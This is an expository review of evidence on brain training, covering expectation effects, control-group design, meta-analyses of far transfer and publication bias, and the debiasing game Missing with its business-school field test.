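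An hour of practice is very unlikely to raise intelligence that much, so something other than the training probably caused the gain. Expectation is an obvious candidate, but Foroughi's team did not randomly assign people to the flyers. The people who chose to answer the suggestive one believed more strongly that intelligence can change. They may have held this belief already, and people who hold it may try harder on a second test whichever flyer they saw. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* raises this possibility but rejects it. The neutral group's lack of improvement is also odd, since people usually do a little better when they repeat this kind of test. With only 50 participants, chance could have exaggerated the gap between the groups.

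Jarrett reports that nearly all earlier brain-training studies had used suggestive advertising, but that doesn't mean all their results were placebo effects. In an ordinary trial, everyone answers the same advertisement before researchers randomly assign them to groups. If both groups still expect to improve, the advertisement's effect cancels out in the comparison. The problem is greatest with a passive control group, because people who came for brain training and didn't get any have little reason to expect higher scores. Foroughi said that the findings "do not invalidate previous work" and that he had tested placebo effects, not whether brain training works.

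### Experiments that manipulated expectations

Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, assigned expectations at random and used a more realistic amount of training. The team included Susanne Jaeggi, who led the original n-back experiments. Participants played either an n-back game or a trivia game at home for 20 sessions of 20 minutes. The researchers told half of each group that training would improve their test performance and the other half that training would worsen it.

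After ten sessions, the researchers gave everyone another round of tests, secretly made easier for people with positive expectations and harder for the rest, so people's own scores seemed to confirm what they had been told.

After training, the 125 people in the analysis took ten tests of memory, attention, spatial ability and fluid intelligence. Overall, people with positive expectations did better than people with negative ones, and n-back players did better than trivia players. The benefit of the n-back did not appear to depend on expectations. Parong and colleagues conclude that differences in expectations cannot fully explain why trained groups outperform control groups.

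The results for fluid intelligence are less favourable to training. Expectations significantly affected scores on both tests of it. The effect was strongest on Raven's matrices, where expectations accounted for about 7% of the variation that pretest scores and the other factors had not explained. The choice of game accounted for about 2%, which was not significant. When the ten tests were analysed separately, only two showed a significant benefit from the n-back game. One was itself an n-back test, and the other was a spatial test about folding paper.

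Both overall effects are also weaker than they first appear. The researchers used one-sided tests, and the usual two-sided tests would have doubled the p-values to about 0.09 for expectations and just over 0.05 for training. A week later, after the researchers had explained the deception, everyone took the cognitive tests again. The overall effect of expectations was no longer significant, but the effect of training was significant, mostly because of the n-back test. Learning the truth may have removed the expectation effect, or the effect may have faded during the week.

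The experiment had no group with neutral expectations, so it can't show whether good expectations raised scores or bad ones lowered them. Ordinary trials don't tell half their participants that training will harm them, so their expectation effect is probably smaller.

Several other teams have changed people's expectations without changing their performance. Gonçalves and colleagues showed some participants a short video about the mental benefits of action games, and the rest a video that presented the game as a break. The first video made people who had taken the pretest more likely to believe the game had helped, but they did not improve significantly more than those who saw the other video. It did not change the beliefs of people who had not taken the pretest. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after the final test, so people may have based their answers partly on how well they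 thought they had done.

They were following up an experiment in which reading about the benefits of video games improved performance on the same attention task after a short session of Sudoku. Gonçalves and colleagues report that Joessel and colleagues repeated that experiment more closely in 2025, with a larger sample, and found that neither positive nor negative expectations had an effect. They also describe four experiments by Vodyanyk and colleagues (2021), who combined encouraging instructions with tasks meant to convince people that they were improving. Performance did not change on any test, including tests of fluid intelligence.

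The findings on visual attention are consistent, since expectations also had no effect on a similar attention task among the ten tests Parong and colleagues used. Trying harder may do little to help a person see a triangle that has already disappeared, whereas they can choose to spend longer on a matrix puzzle.

The main conflict is over fluid intelligence, where Parong and colleagues found an effect of expectations and Vodyanyk and colleagues did not. This may be because several weeks of training build stronger expectations than a brief session. A large trial could test this by randomly assigning people to positive, neutral or negative messages about the training, and to short or long training. Recording how long they spend on each puzzle would also help show whether expectations change scores by changing how hard people try.

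### Problems with active controls

Defenders of brain training reply that an active control group can hide a real benefit. Green, Bavelier and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement*, give the example of early studies of action games, which used Tetris as the control because it was engaging but seemed to lack the features that make action games good training. Later research suggested that Tetris exercises some of the same abilities. If both groups had improved equally, researchers could have wrongly concluded that action games do nothing.

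Adding a passive group can sometimes show whether the active control activity also trains the ability. If it does, people who do it should improve more than people who do nothing. In Redick and colleagues' trial, neither the n-back players nor the visual search players outperformed the untrained group, so a benefit from visual search does not explain the n-back's lack of advantage. Kable and colleagues' comparison with people who only took the tests suggests the same for Lumosity, but this evidence is weaker because the comparison was not randomised.

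If both active groups outperform the passive one, as in the invented example, the cause could be either expectation or training. A better test would use two control activities that people expect to help equally, only one of which makes heavy demands on working memory. The defenders would be right if only the demanding activity raised scores, but expectation or effort would be the better explanation if both did.

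A comparison with an active control group can still be unfair if the control task is too easy. Gobet and Sala discuss a laboratory in Padua that reported medium to large benefits from a memory program for older adults, while other laboratories using the same program found small benefits or none. The control groups in Padua often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which is unlikely to make anyone expect a better memory. When another team compared the program with a demanding visual search task, it found small near transfer and no far transfer.

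Dull control activities can also bias the comparison because bored people may quit. Suppose 10 of 100 controls leave, and that they would have scored 10 points lower than the others on the final test. Their departure raises the control group's average by one point, which makes the training look worse. If the most able people left instead, the training would look better. Researchers can check for this bias by reporting dropout in each group and comparing the pretest scores of those who left and those who stayed. They can reduce it by giving the final test to people who have stopped training. In Parong and colleagues' experiment, however, dropout did not differ significantly among the four combinations of game and expectation.

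The defenders' most direct evidence is that active and passive control groups often perform alike. In *Quantifying the Difference between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions*, Au, Gibson and colleagues (2020) combined 34 meta-analyses and, separately, 42 studies that each had both kinds of control group. Neither analysis showed a meaningful difference between the two kinds. This supports the argument Au's team had made earlier about the n-back trials, that expectation does little to raise scores.

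Gobet and Sala object that the 34 meta-analyses share many of the same studies and that Au's team mixed near transfer, where they see little or no placebo effect, with far transfer. The overlap does not affect the analysis of 42 studies, which is also more convincing because it compares groups within the same experiment. But mixing near and far transfer could still make a placebo effect look smaller if it occurs only on reasoning tests. Gobet and Sala estimate that the placebo effect for far transfer from working-memory training is at most 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations.

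Au and colleagues acknowledge that the control activities in these studies may have been too unconvincing to produce a placebo effect. If so, the equal results of the two control groups would be weak evidence about whether the trained group benefited from expectation. *Working Memory Training and Speech in Noise Comprehension in Older Adults* makes a similar point about Cogmed, whose placebo version may demand too little effort to match the real program.

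To decide between these readings, researchers would need trials that compare a trained group with active and passive control groups and also measure expectations and effort. If the active controls expected as much improvement as the trained group and still did no better than the passive controls, researchers could set aside expectation as an explanation. But detecting a placebo effect of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 people per group, by the same calculation as for earlier trials.

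### Better trials for an effect that may not exist

Green and colleagues, a group of 48 researchers that included Jaeggi, Klingberg and Ball, proposed standards that depend on a study's purpose. They want researchers to say at the start which of four types of study they are running.

| Type of study | Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Can people complete the program? | Often none |
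| Mechanistic | How does the program work? | An activity that lacks only the supposed active ingredient, ideally with a passive group as well |
| Efficacy | Does it work when people use it exactly as intended? | A placebo activity and a passive group |
| Effectiveness | Does it work in everyday conditions? | Usual practice, or a treatment already shown to work |

A feasibility study might show that children with attention problems will complete a program at home, but not that the program helps them. An efficacy study may not predict results in schools, where pupils miss sessions and teachers have other duties. Green and colleagues also recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance and using much larger samples than most earlier studies did.

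Another good reason to include a group that carries on as usual is that a program may replace something useful. Both the training and the placebo activity might then do harm, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. In the Melbourne trial, memory training replaced school lessons, and the comparison with ordinary lessons showed lower maths scores in the trained group.

Green and colleagues chose not to discuss whether cognitive training works and called for more funding to run better trials. Gobet and Sala agree with many of the methods but think the priorities are wrong. In their reading of the pooled evidence, far transfer is zero once researchers use active controls and allow for unpublished results, so the extra funding would pay for better studies of an effect that probably doesn't exist.

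They disagree about why results vary so much. Green and colleagues assume that different programs will have different effects, so they dislike the question "Does brain training work?" and compare it to asking whether drugs work. Gobet and Sala reply that chance alone produces a lot of variation. They borrow an example from a textbook on meta-analysis, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. It used a single true correlation of .33 and about 40 people per study, but the resulting correlations ranged from –.10 to .56. The computer also assigned the organisations' characteristics at random, yet a reader can find plausible patterns in the results, such as a significant correlation in 83% of the studies of large organisations but only 50% of those of small ones.

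They make a similar argument against the idea that training helps only some people. If it helped some and left the rest unchanged, the average effect would be above zero, so for the average to be zero, training would also have to harm some people, which seems absurd. The logic is sound, but it requires the average to be exactly zero, which no set of trials can show. If one person in five gained 0.3 standard deviations and the rest did not change, the average gain would be only 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

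Even so, an effect that small gives funders little reason to keep paying for trials of new memory games. Gobet and Sala recommend that researchers first work out which strategies people use and build computer models of both the training and the tests, then run trials only on programs that produce transfer in the model. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* is more hopeful and describes far transfer as "still hotly debated", but it also calls for a better account of how training is supposed to work. Both proposals would make failures more informative, because a failed trial can show that a specific prediction about how the program works was wrong. Without such a prediction, designers can respond to a failure by changing the game and trying again.

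## What the pooled studies of brain training show

Two open letters in 2014, one from critics of brain training and one from its supporters, reached opposite conclusions about the same body of research. Simons and colleagues set out to explain how experts could disagree so completely.

In their letters, the critics and supporters agreed that companies often exaggerate and that trials with active control groups are more convincing. But they were answering slightly different questions. The critics wrote about games sold to the public as protection against decline, while the supporters defended "certain" training programs. A program could help some patients pay attention even if healthy customers had no good reason to buy it.

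The two sides still disagreed about what counts as compelling evidence. The supporters had published a list of 132 papers, which Simons and colleagues sorted by type.

| Type of paper | Number |
|---|---|
| Review or meta-analysis with no new data | 21 |
| Training study with no test of transfer | 5 |
| No control group | 14 |
| Control group, but no random assignment | 6 |
| Randomised: papers from the ACTIVE trial | 15 |
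| Randomised: other trials with a passive control group | 22 |
| Randomised: other trials with an active control group | 49 |

There are 86 papers from randomised trials, which fits the supporters' claim that there were dozens. But 15 of them come from a single trial, and more than a third of the 86 had no active control group.

Simons and colleagues also checked the studies against a list of good practices, which were to register plans in advance, assign large numbers of people at random, match the groups' expectations, report every test given, correct for the number of tests and disclose when several papers describe the same experiment. No study met all of these standards. They were strict, since preregistration was still new to psychology, but some of the failures were serious. For example, if a program does nothing and researchers give ten unrelated tests, the chance that at least one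 will be significant at the 5% level is 1 – 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the paper reports only that test, the program will appear to work.

Some researchers claimed more than their statistics supported. In the abstract of a study of 55 people, researchers reported that 20 hours of the puzzle game *Cut the Rope* improved executive control more than three other games did. Simons and colleagues found no significant difference in improvement between the groups on any test (p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.86).

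The evidence for *Brain Age*, which Nintendo promoted as a way to make better decisions, was also thin. Two studies by Ryuta Kawashima, the neuroscientist who appears as a character in the game, and his colleagues reported the largest benefits. In one, 14 older adults played *Brain Age* for about five hours and 14 others played *Tetris*. The *Brain Age* players improved more on two tests of speed and two of executive function, but not on attention or memory. In a study of a similar Nintendo game, *Big Brain Academy*, 78 older adults each spent 20 hours on the game and 20 hours reading. Neither activity improved reasoning or speed more than the other.

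Simons and colleagues found extensive evidence that people improve at the trained tasks, less evidence for near transfer, and little for far transfer or everyday benefits. They chose to review the studies that companies and supporters cited, which were presumably the most favourable. But they judged the studies one at a time, which does not give an average effect. That requires a meta-analysis.

### Small trials and missing results

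A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from different trials, giving larger trials more weight. This reduces the influence of chance, but the average will still be wrong if the available trials are a biased selection.

Small trials make such bias more likely because they have low statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with 20 people per group, the typical size in this field, has only about a 15% chance of a significant result. Any significant result will exaggerate the effect, because a difference between groups of 20 has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations, more than twice the true effect, to be significant.

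Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so trials that reach significance by luck appear in print while many others do not. One sign of this publication bias is that published small trials tend to show larger effects than big ones, because a small trial needs a large effect to reach significance.

Statisticians use this pattern to estimate what the average effect would be without the bias. In an invented example, the average effect is 0.20 in trials with about 20 people per group (a standard error of 0.3) and 0.08 in trials with 200 per group (a standard error of 0.1). A method called PET draws a straight line through these two points and extends it to a standard error of zero, as in an infinitely large trial, which gives an estimate of 0.02. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead and gives 0.065. A third method, trim-and-fill, estimates how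 many unfavourable results are missing and adds estimates of them to the data.

All three methods assume that small trials show larger effects because of selection. But small trials can also show larger effects for other reasons, such as closer supervision, so the corrected figures are rough estimates.

### Working-memory training

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 87 publications containing 145 comparisons between trained and control groups. Right after training, trained participants did better on tests of working memory. Compared with active control groups, they showed no convincing improvement in verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading or arithmetic. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports average effect sizes of about 0.8 for the trained tasks or very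 similar ones, 0.3 for other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 for far transfer.

Melby-Lervåg and her colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not show more far transfer. This is evidence against the theory that a larger working memory improves reasoning. It is weaker evidence against the claim that n-back training helps the particular people who show near transfer, because you can't tell from a study's average which participants improved.

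The pattern is clearest in a meta-analysis of older adults. *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 43 studies with 2,140 participants and separated the results by how closely each test resembled the training. It then reanalysed 44 studies of younger adults from Melby-Lervåg's collection in the same way. The table gives the average advantage of the trained groups (g), before any correction for publication bias.

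| Tests | Older adults | Younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Near transfer (other memory tasks) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Far transfer, all control groups | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Far transfer, passive or undemanding controls | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Far transfer, active controls | –0.01 | 0.06 |

If the groups start level, an advantage of 0.88 standard deviations puts the average trained older person ahead of about 81% of the control group on the trained tasks. That figure falls to 61% on other memory tasks and 55% on far-transfer tests, where 50% would mean no benefit. The benefit also declines gradually within near transfer. Older adults gained 0.35 on variants of the game they had practised, 0.23 on other tests of short-term or working memory, and 0.19 on tasks such as recalling a list of words. The common-elements theory predicts this kind of decline.

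Against active control groups, far transfer in older adults was essentially zero, at –0.01 (95% confidence interval –0.11 to 0.09). Placebo effects can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between this estimate and the 0.26 found against non-active controls, because the two sets of studies differ in other ways. Ten of the 43 studies came from the Padua laboratory, which reported unusually large benefits from unusually short training. Sala and colleagues classified all of the laboratory's control groups as non-active, including some that the original researchers had called active. This is reasonable because the activities were so undemanding, but it excludes some of the most favourable results from the –0.01 estimate.

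Younger adults improved more than older adults at the trained tasks but had no clear advantage on tests of whether the training transferred to other tasks.

### Chess, music and video games

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala and colleagues, tested whether richer activities improve thinking in general, even if working-memory games don't. It used a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the averages from several meta-analyses, mainly to find out whether they differ by more than chance. The researchers made sure that no study appeared in more than one of the meta-analyses, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

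The analysis compared far transfer across ten combinations of activity and age group, covering 233 samples in total. Exergames combine mental tasks with physical exercise.

| Training | All studies | Active controls only (samples) | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typical children | 0.13 | 0.01 (15) | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.08 (12) | 0.02 |
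| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 (27) | –0.01 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | –0.02 (16) | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 (25) | –0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 (6) | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | –0.03 (4) | –0.03 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 (18) | –0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 (3) | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 (8) | –0.02 |
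| Overall | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The table gives no reason to prefer music or chess to memory games for improving thinking in general. In the first column, the average effect of music is almost five times that of video games for older adults, but each average comes from a limited number of people, so the ten averages would differ somewhat even if every activity had the same effect. Chance alone would be expected to give them a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the actual figure was about 0.04.

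Some rows are based on little evidence. For example, only three chess studies had an active control group. In the studies of non-action games, some of the active controls used brain-training programs such as Lumosity, so those comparisons could miss a benefit that both activities shared. The ten rows exclude commercial brain-training packages because Sala and colleagues found no suitable meta-analysis of them. The best evidence on those packages is still the individual trials and the review by Simons and colleagues.

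In 2010, Shawn Green, Alexandre Pouget and Daphne Bavelier reported that action games improve probabilistic inference. Their participants judged, for example, which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. Action-game players answered faster without making more mistakes, and so did people whom the researchers had trained on an action game. The researchers concluded that the players were extracting more information from each moment of evidence. Probabilistic inference here means that the brain combines many weak signals into one decision within seconds. It involves no base rates or stated probabilities, so it is very different from working out what a positive medical test means.

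Researchers disagree about the size of the benefit even for perception and attention. Sala and colleagues list a 2014 paper by van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues among the replications that found smaller effects than the early studies, or none. Bediou and colleagues (2018), in another meta-analysis of action-game training, reported an average benefit of 0.34. Sala and colleagues consider this an overestimate because the results were skewed in a way consistent with publication bias. Simons and colleagues rate the action-game trials among the best designed in the field, but add that none had tested a meaningful everyday task such as driving.

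Choosing games that exercise reasoning does not seem to be enough to improve it either. Simons and colleagues describe an experiment in which 209 young adults played casual video games for 15 hours. Players whose games drew on reasoning and memory improved no more on tests of those abilities than players whose games did not.

### Could an average of zero hide a benefit?

The estimate of exactly zero depends partly on how Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias. For action games, PET gave an effect of –0.42, which would mean the games do serious harm. The researchers assumed that training cannot make people worse, so they rejected this figure and used trim-and-fill instead. When PET showed no sign of a benefit, their general rule was to choose the corrected estimate closest to zero, so it is not surprising that the corrected averages cluster around zero.

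Correcting for publication bias changes the conclusion very little. Without this correction, Sala and colleagues pooled all 134 samples with active controls and found an average effect of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.07. Even the uncorrected result supports only a very small benefit.

Another objection is that the average mixes effective programs with useless ones. Pergher and colleagues similarly thought the n-back trials were too different to pool. Meta-analysts can check this by measuring heterogeneity, the variation between results that chance does not explain. Suppose half of all programs improved reasoning by 0.4 and the other half did nothing. The average would be 0.2, and the true effects would have a standard deviation of 0.2. The trials' results would then differ more than their sample sizes could explain.

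Sala and colleagues found statistically significant variation in true effects across all 233 samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Among the 134 samples with active controls, the standard deviation was only about 0.05, and the variation was no longer significant. This suggests that much of the disagreement between studies came from their control groups rather than from differences between programs. If the 0.05 estimate is right, nearly all programs have true effects between about –0.08 and 0.14, so even the better ones do little for general thinking.

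This is good evidence against the idea that many programs work and many others don't, but it doesn't rule out a rare success. If one program in a hundred had an effect of 0.4 and the rest had none, the standard deviation of the true effects would be only 0.04, and the analysis would almost certainly not detect that variation. A particular program could still be shown to work, but that would require a large trial of that program.

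Low heterogeneity is also weak evidence about whether some people benefit, because the trials would still agree with one another if each had the same share of people who benefit. But the average effect limits how much those people could have gained. If it is at most 0.07 and nobody gets worse, a fifth of the participants could have gained an average of at most 0.35. A gain of that size would be worth having, but researchers would need to find a way to identify these people before training, or show in a new trial that the same kind of person benefits again.

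The analysis also leaves out delayed effects, because Sala and colleagues used only tests taken right after training. Few studies had followed people for longer. In the older-adults meta-analysis, 13 of the 38 far-transfer studies included a follow-up, and the average advantage at follow-up was 0.24, twice the immediate figure. Sala and colleagues call this unreliable because so few studies reported it. Discussing near transfer, they suggest that researchers may skip follow-ups when the first results are disappointing, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The Mainz trial, which found its main benefits after six months or more, was published five years later and is in neither analysis.

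### A newer meta-analysis of older adults

*Effectiveness of cognitive interventions in healthy aging*, a 2026 meta-analysis, sounds much more positive. Pegoraro, Veronelli and colleagues pooled 43 studies of healthy people over 60 and recommend cognitive training as an effective way to promote cognitive health. Trained people had an advantage of 0.26 on short tests of overall mental functioning, such as those used to screen for dementia, and 0.16 on long-term memory. Their advantage on fluid reasoning, the outcome closest to judgment, was also 0.16 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.29), based on 18 studies with 1,235 people. The researchers found no effect on psychological outcomes such as quality of life.

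These figures differ less from the older ones than the conclusions do. Of the 51 studies in the wider review, only 37% had an active control group, and the most common control activity was physical exercise. The right comparison is therefore with the 0.12 that Sala and colleagues found for older adults across all types of control group, which is well within the new interval. Pegoraro and colleagues did not report separate results for active controls. When they repeated the analysis without studies at serious or critical risk of bias, the advantage in fluid reasoning fell to 0.11, with an interval of –0.03 to 0.26 that includes zero.

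The researchers also grouped the tests by the ability they measured rather than by how much they resembled the training. Most of the programs trained several abilities at once, so some of the gains may be near transfer. Effects did seem to vary in fluid reasoning, where the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across tests, falling to 0.10 without the high-risk studies. The researchers searched for studies in May 2023, so the evidence is older than the paper's date suggests.

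### From pooled results to judgment

The far-transfer tests in these meta-analyses covered fluid reasoning, speed, language and school subjects. None of them measured calibration, confirmation bias or the use of base rates, so an average effect near zero is not direct evidence that brain training leaves judgment unchanged.

The pooled results are strong evidence against the usual explanation of how brain training would improve judgment, which is that it first raises general ability. By the same calculation as for the n-back, even a gain in general ability of 0.07 standard deviations, the top of the range for studies with active controls, would improve probabilistic reasoning by only about 0.02 standard deviations. To improve judgment by more than that, a game would probably have to teach something about judgment itself.

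## A detective game that teaches players to notice their biases

Some games teach judgment itself. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, invited teams to build games for its Sirius program. The games were meant to train people to recognise and reduce biases common in intelligence analysis. One of them, a detective game called *Missing*, has produced the best evidence so far that a game can improve a decision outside it.

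*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), the report on the game, opens with an example of the harm such biases can do. According to a presidential commission, American analysts before the Iraq War were so sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they accepted information that fitted this view and discounted information that did not.

Sirius covered six biases, three in each of two phases. The first phase dealt with confirmation bias and two others:

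- The fundamental attribution error is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better.
- Bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people.

The second phase dealt with three more:

- Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first number or piece of information one considers.
- Projection bias is assuming that other people share one's own feelings, thoughts and values.
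- Representativeness bias is judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. It includes ignoring base rates, the mistake most people make in the virus problem.

Several competing teams tested their games three times in each phase, and only the best performers went on to the next round. *The Design and Development of Serious Games Using Iterative Evaluation* (Symborski, Barton and colleagues, 2017) describes how one of the only two teams to complete the program, led by the company Leidos, built *Missing* and its sequel.

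### One episode of *Missing*

The player is an amateur detective in present-day New York, searching for a neighbour, Terry Hughes, whose employer has involved her in a fraud. Each of the game's three episodes consists of play followed by a lesson.

The player explores places such as an apartment, questions other characters, and uses a smartphone to send messages and photograph evidence. The player has to make decisions on thin evidence, such as how to test a suspicion or explain why somebody behaved oddly. In an invented example, a player suspects a man of hiding documents. Asking whether he was in the building that day could clear him, while asking who has seen him acting secretively could hardly do so.

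In the lesson, called an after-action review, experts define the three biases and describe real cases, including the one about Iraq. The player then estimates how biased their own decisions were, which the game uses to measure bias blind spot. Next, the game shows the player how biased each decision actually was and how to avoid the mistake. Before the next episode begins, the player works through practice problems with immediate feedback.

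Symborski and colleagues deliberately put the play before the lesson. Players who do not yet know what the game is about are more likely to make the mistakes, so the lesson is about something they have just done. In trials of the second game, many players objected to being told that they were biased and paid less attention to later feedback, so the designers rewrote the messages to say that bias might have affected the answer.

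The first version of *Missing* reduced the fundamental attribution error by 55% and bias blind spot by 45%, but confirmation bias by only 2.2%. The team then added four more situations that tempt players into confirmation bias, along with the practice problems, and the final version reduced confirmation bias by 28.5%. This suggests that players need practice as well as an explanation, but the team compared different groups of players and made both changes together, so the results don't show which change helped.

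Members of the same team wrote the tests of bias and revised the game to raise scores on them. Scores may therefore rise because the game prepares players for particular kinds of question, even if it doesn't improve their judgment.

### The card task and the rule behind it

The game teaches players about confirmation bias through three kinds of problem, which Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) describe in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The best known is the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. In a typical version, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

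| Card | What on the back would break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number | Yes |
| D | Nothing | No |
| 4 | Nothing | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

Many people choose A and 4. A vowel behind the 4 would fit the rule, and a consonant would not break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. The 7 matters because a vowel on its back would prove the rule false. The game teaches players to test any claim of the form "if P, then Q" by looking for cases of P without Q.

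The second kind of problem is about causes. Suppose a cake turns out well after the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the baker thinks the honey was responsible. To test this, many people would keep the honey and change something else. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and change nothing else. If the cake is just as good, the honey was not the reason.

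In the third, the player has to find out whether somebody is an extravert. Asking what they enjoy about parties draws extraverted answers from almost anyone. The game teaches players to also ask questions that might reveal an introvert.

The three problems look different, but each requires a test that could prove the player's idea wrong, so this is fairly pure rule training.

### Two experiments with a game and a video

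Morewedge and colleagues compared each game, which took about an hour, with a 30-minute video on the same three biases. The video defined each bias, dramatized examples of it and suggested ways to avoid it, but viewers got no practice or feedback.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 278 people in Pittsburgh, mostly young and with some college education, to the game or the video. Of these, 243 completed the laboratory session (160 with the game and 83 with the video). Participants took tests of all three biases before and right after training, and 196 took them again online eight weeks later. The second experiment tested the sequel on the other three biases. Of 269 people, 238 completed the session and 192 took the final test after 12 weeks.

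Bias scores ran from 0, for no biased answers, to 100. The first game initially reduced bias by 46% overall, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 27. The reduction was still 35% after eight weeks. The video reduced bias by 19% at first and 20% after eight weeks. In the second experiment, the game reduced bias by 32% at first and 24% after 12 weeks, compared with 26% and 19% for the video.

The table shows the improvement in each bias as a standardised effect size. "Later" means eight weeks for the first three biases and 12 weeks for the others.

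| Bias | Game, right after | Game, later | Video, right after | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection bias | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness bias | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

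The largest gains were on representativeness bias, which matters most for problems like the one about the virus. Twelve weeks later, people who had watched the video avoided this bias about as well as those who had played the game. Rules such as "consider the base rate" may be easy enough to explain that a game adds little. The anchoring results are less trustworthy because the questions in that test did not consistently measure the same thing.

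These effects can't be compared directly with the much smaller ones from brain training, because they measure improvement from the pretest rather than an advantage over another group. The figures for the first game are also consistent with a formula that divides the average improvement by how much improvement varied between people, rather than by how much scores varied. If so, and if scores on the two occasions correlate at 0.7, the game's overall effect of 1.68 in the first experiment would be about 1.3 on the usual scale.

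Right after training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on naming and telling apart the first three biases, compared with 59 for those who had played the game. Yet the video group committed the biases more often, so being able to name a bias is not enough to avoid it.

### What would have happened without training

Random assignment in these experiments makes the game's advantage over the video believable. But every participant received training, so the results don't show how much either the game or the video helped compared with no training. Some of the improvement in both groups could have come from having taken similar tests before, or from knowing that the researchers hoped to see less bias.

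This makes the most interesting result of the first experiment hard to interpret. The researchers had tested six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. In the test for one untaught form, people guessed the rule behind three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. In another, they judged from a table of results whether two things go together. In the third, they chose between a person with many striking qualities, good and bad, and someone more ordinary.

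| Forms of confirmation bias | Improvement right after the game | Improvement after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taught in the game | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Not taught in the game | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalised, and it may have. But if players were applying the training, it is odd that most of the improvement faded on the problems they had practised and lasted on the ones they had not. The pattern could also arise if people get better at the untaught problems just by seeing them again in the tests. The difference at eight weeks was not significant after adjustment for pretest scores, so chance may also explain part of the pattern.

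Other researchers have since included an untrained group. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes two experiments in which Rhodes and colleagues compared *Missing* and four other games (*MACBETH*, *Heuristica*, *Cycles* and *Enemy of Reason*) with a video on the same biases and an unrelated video. People who had watched the unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than they had been right after it, so repeating the tests seems to help. The games reduced bias by more than this, and four of the five also outperformed the video about biases after eight weeks.

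In their second experiment, Rhodes and colleagues tested the three games that had outperformed the video immediately after training in their first experiment. After 12 weeks, none still outperformed the video. Similarly, in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment, the game's overall advantage had shrunk to about four percentage points and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.057). So the training appears to work, at least on tests of bias, but the case for using a game instead of a good video is weaker.

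### An unannounced business case

People who have just spent an hour learning about bias know what a bias test measures. According to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that training could help without such reminders, because "the world doesn't provide cues". To check whether it could, Sellier and colleagues hid a bias test in an ordinary business class.

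The participants were graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school. The school offered them free training in managerial decision-making, and 316 of the 318 students volunteered. They played *Missing* for 80 to 100 minutes in one of many sessions held over 20 days. Either before or after playing, they also worked on a business case in one of their courses. The case was not listed in the syllabus, different staff taught it, and nobody connected it to the game. The analysis covers the 290 students who were certain they had not seen the case before.

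In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day, when the engine might fail. Withdrawing would mean a certain, substantial loss. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after lifting off in unusually cold weather.

The students had two graphs, one of past races in which the engine failed and one of races in which it did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six failures were spread between 12°C and 24°C. The failures alone show no clear link with temperature. But if all 15 races without a failure took place above 18°C, then every race below 18°C had an engine failure, and racing at 5°C looks very risky. A student who wants to race and looks only at the first graph will miss this.

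Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, which was the inferior choice, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played. Training was therefore associated with a fall of about 13 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 24), or 19% in relative terms. By a common conversion, that is about a third of a standard deviation. Most trained students still chose to race, but if the game caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about one in seven or eight.

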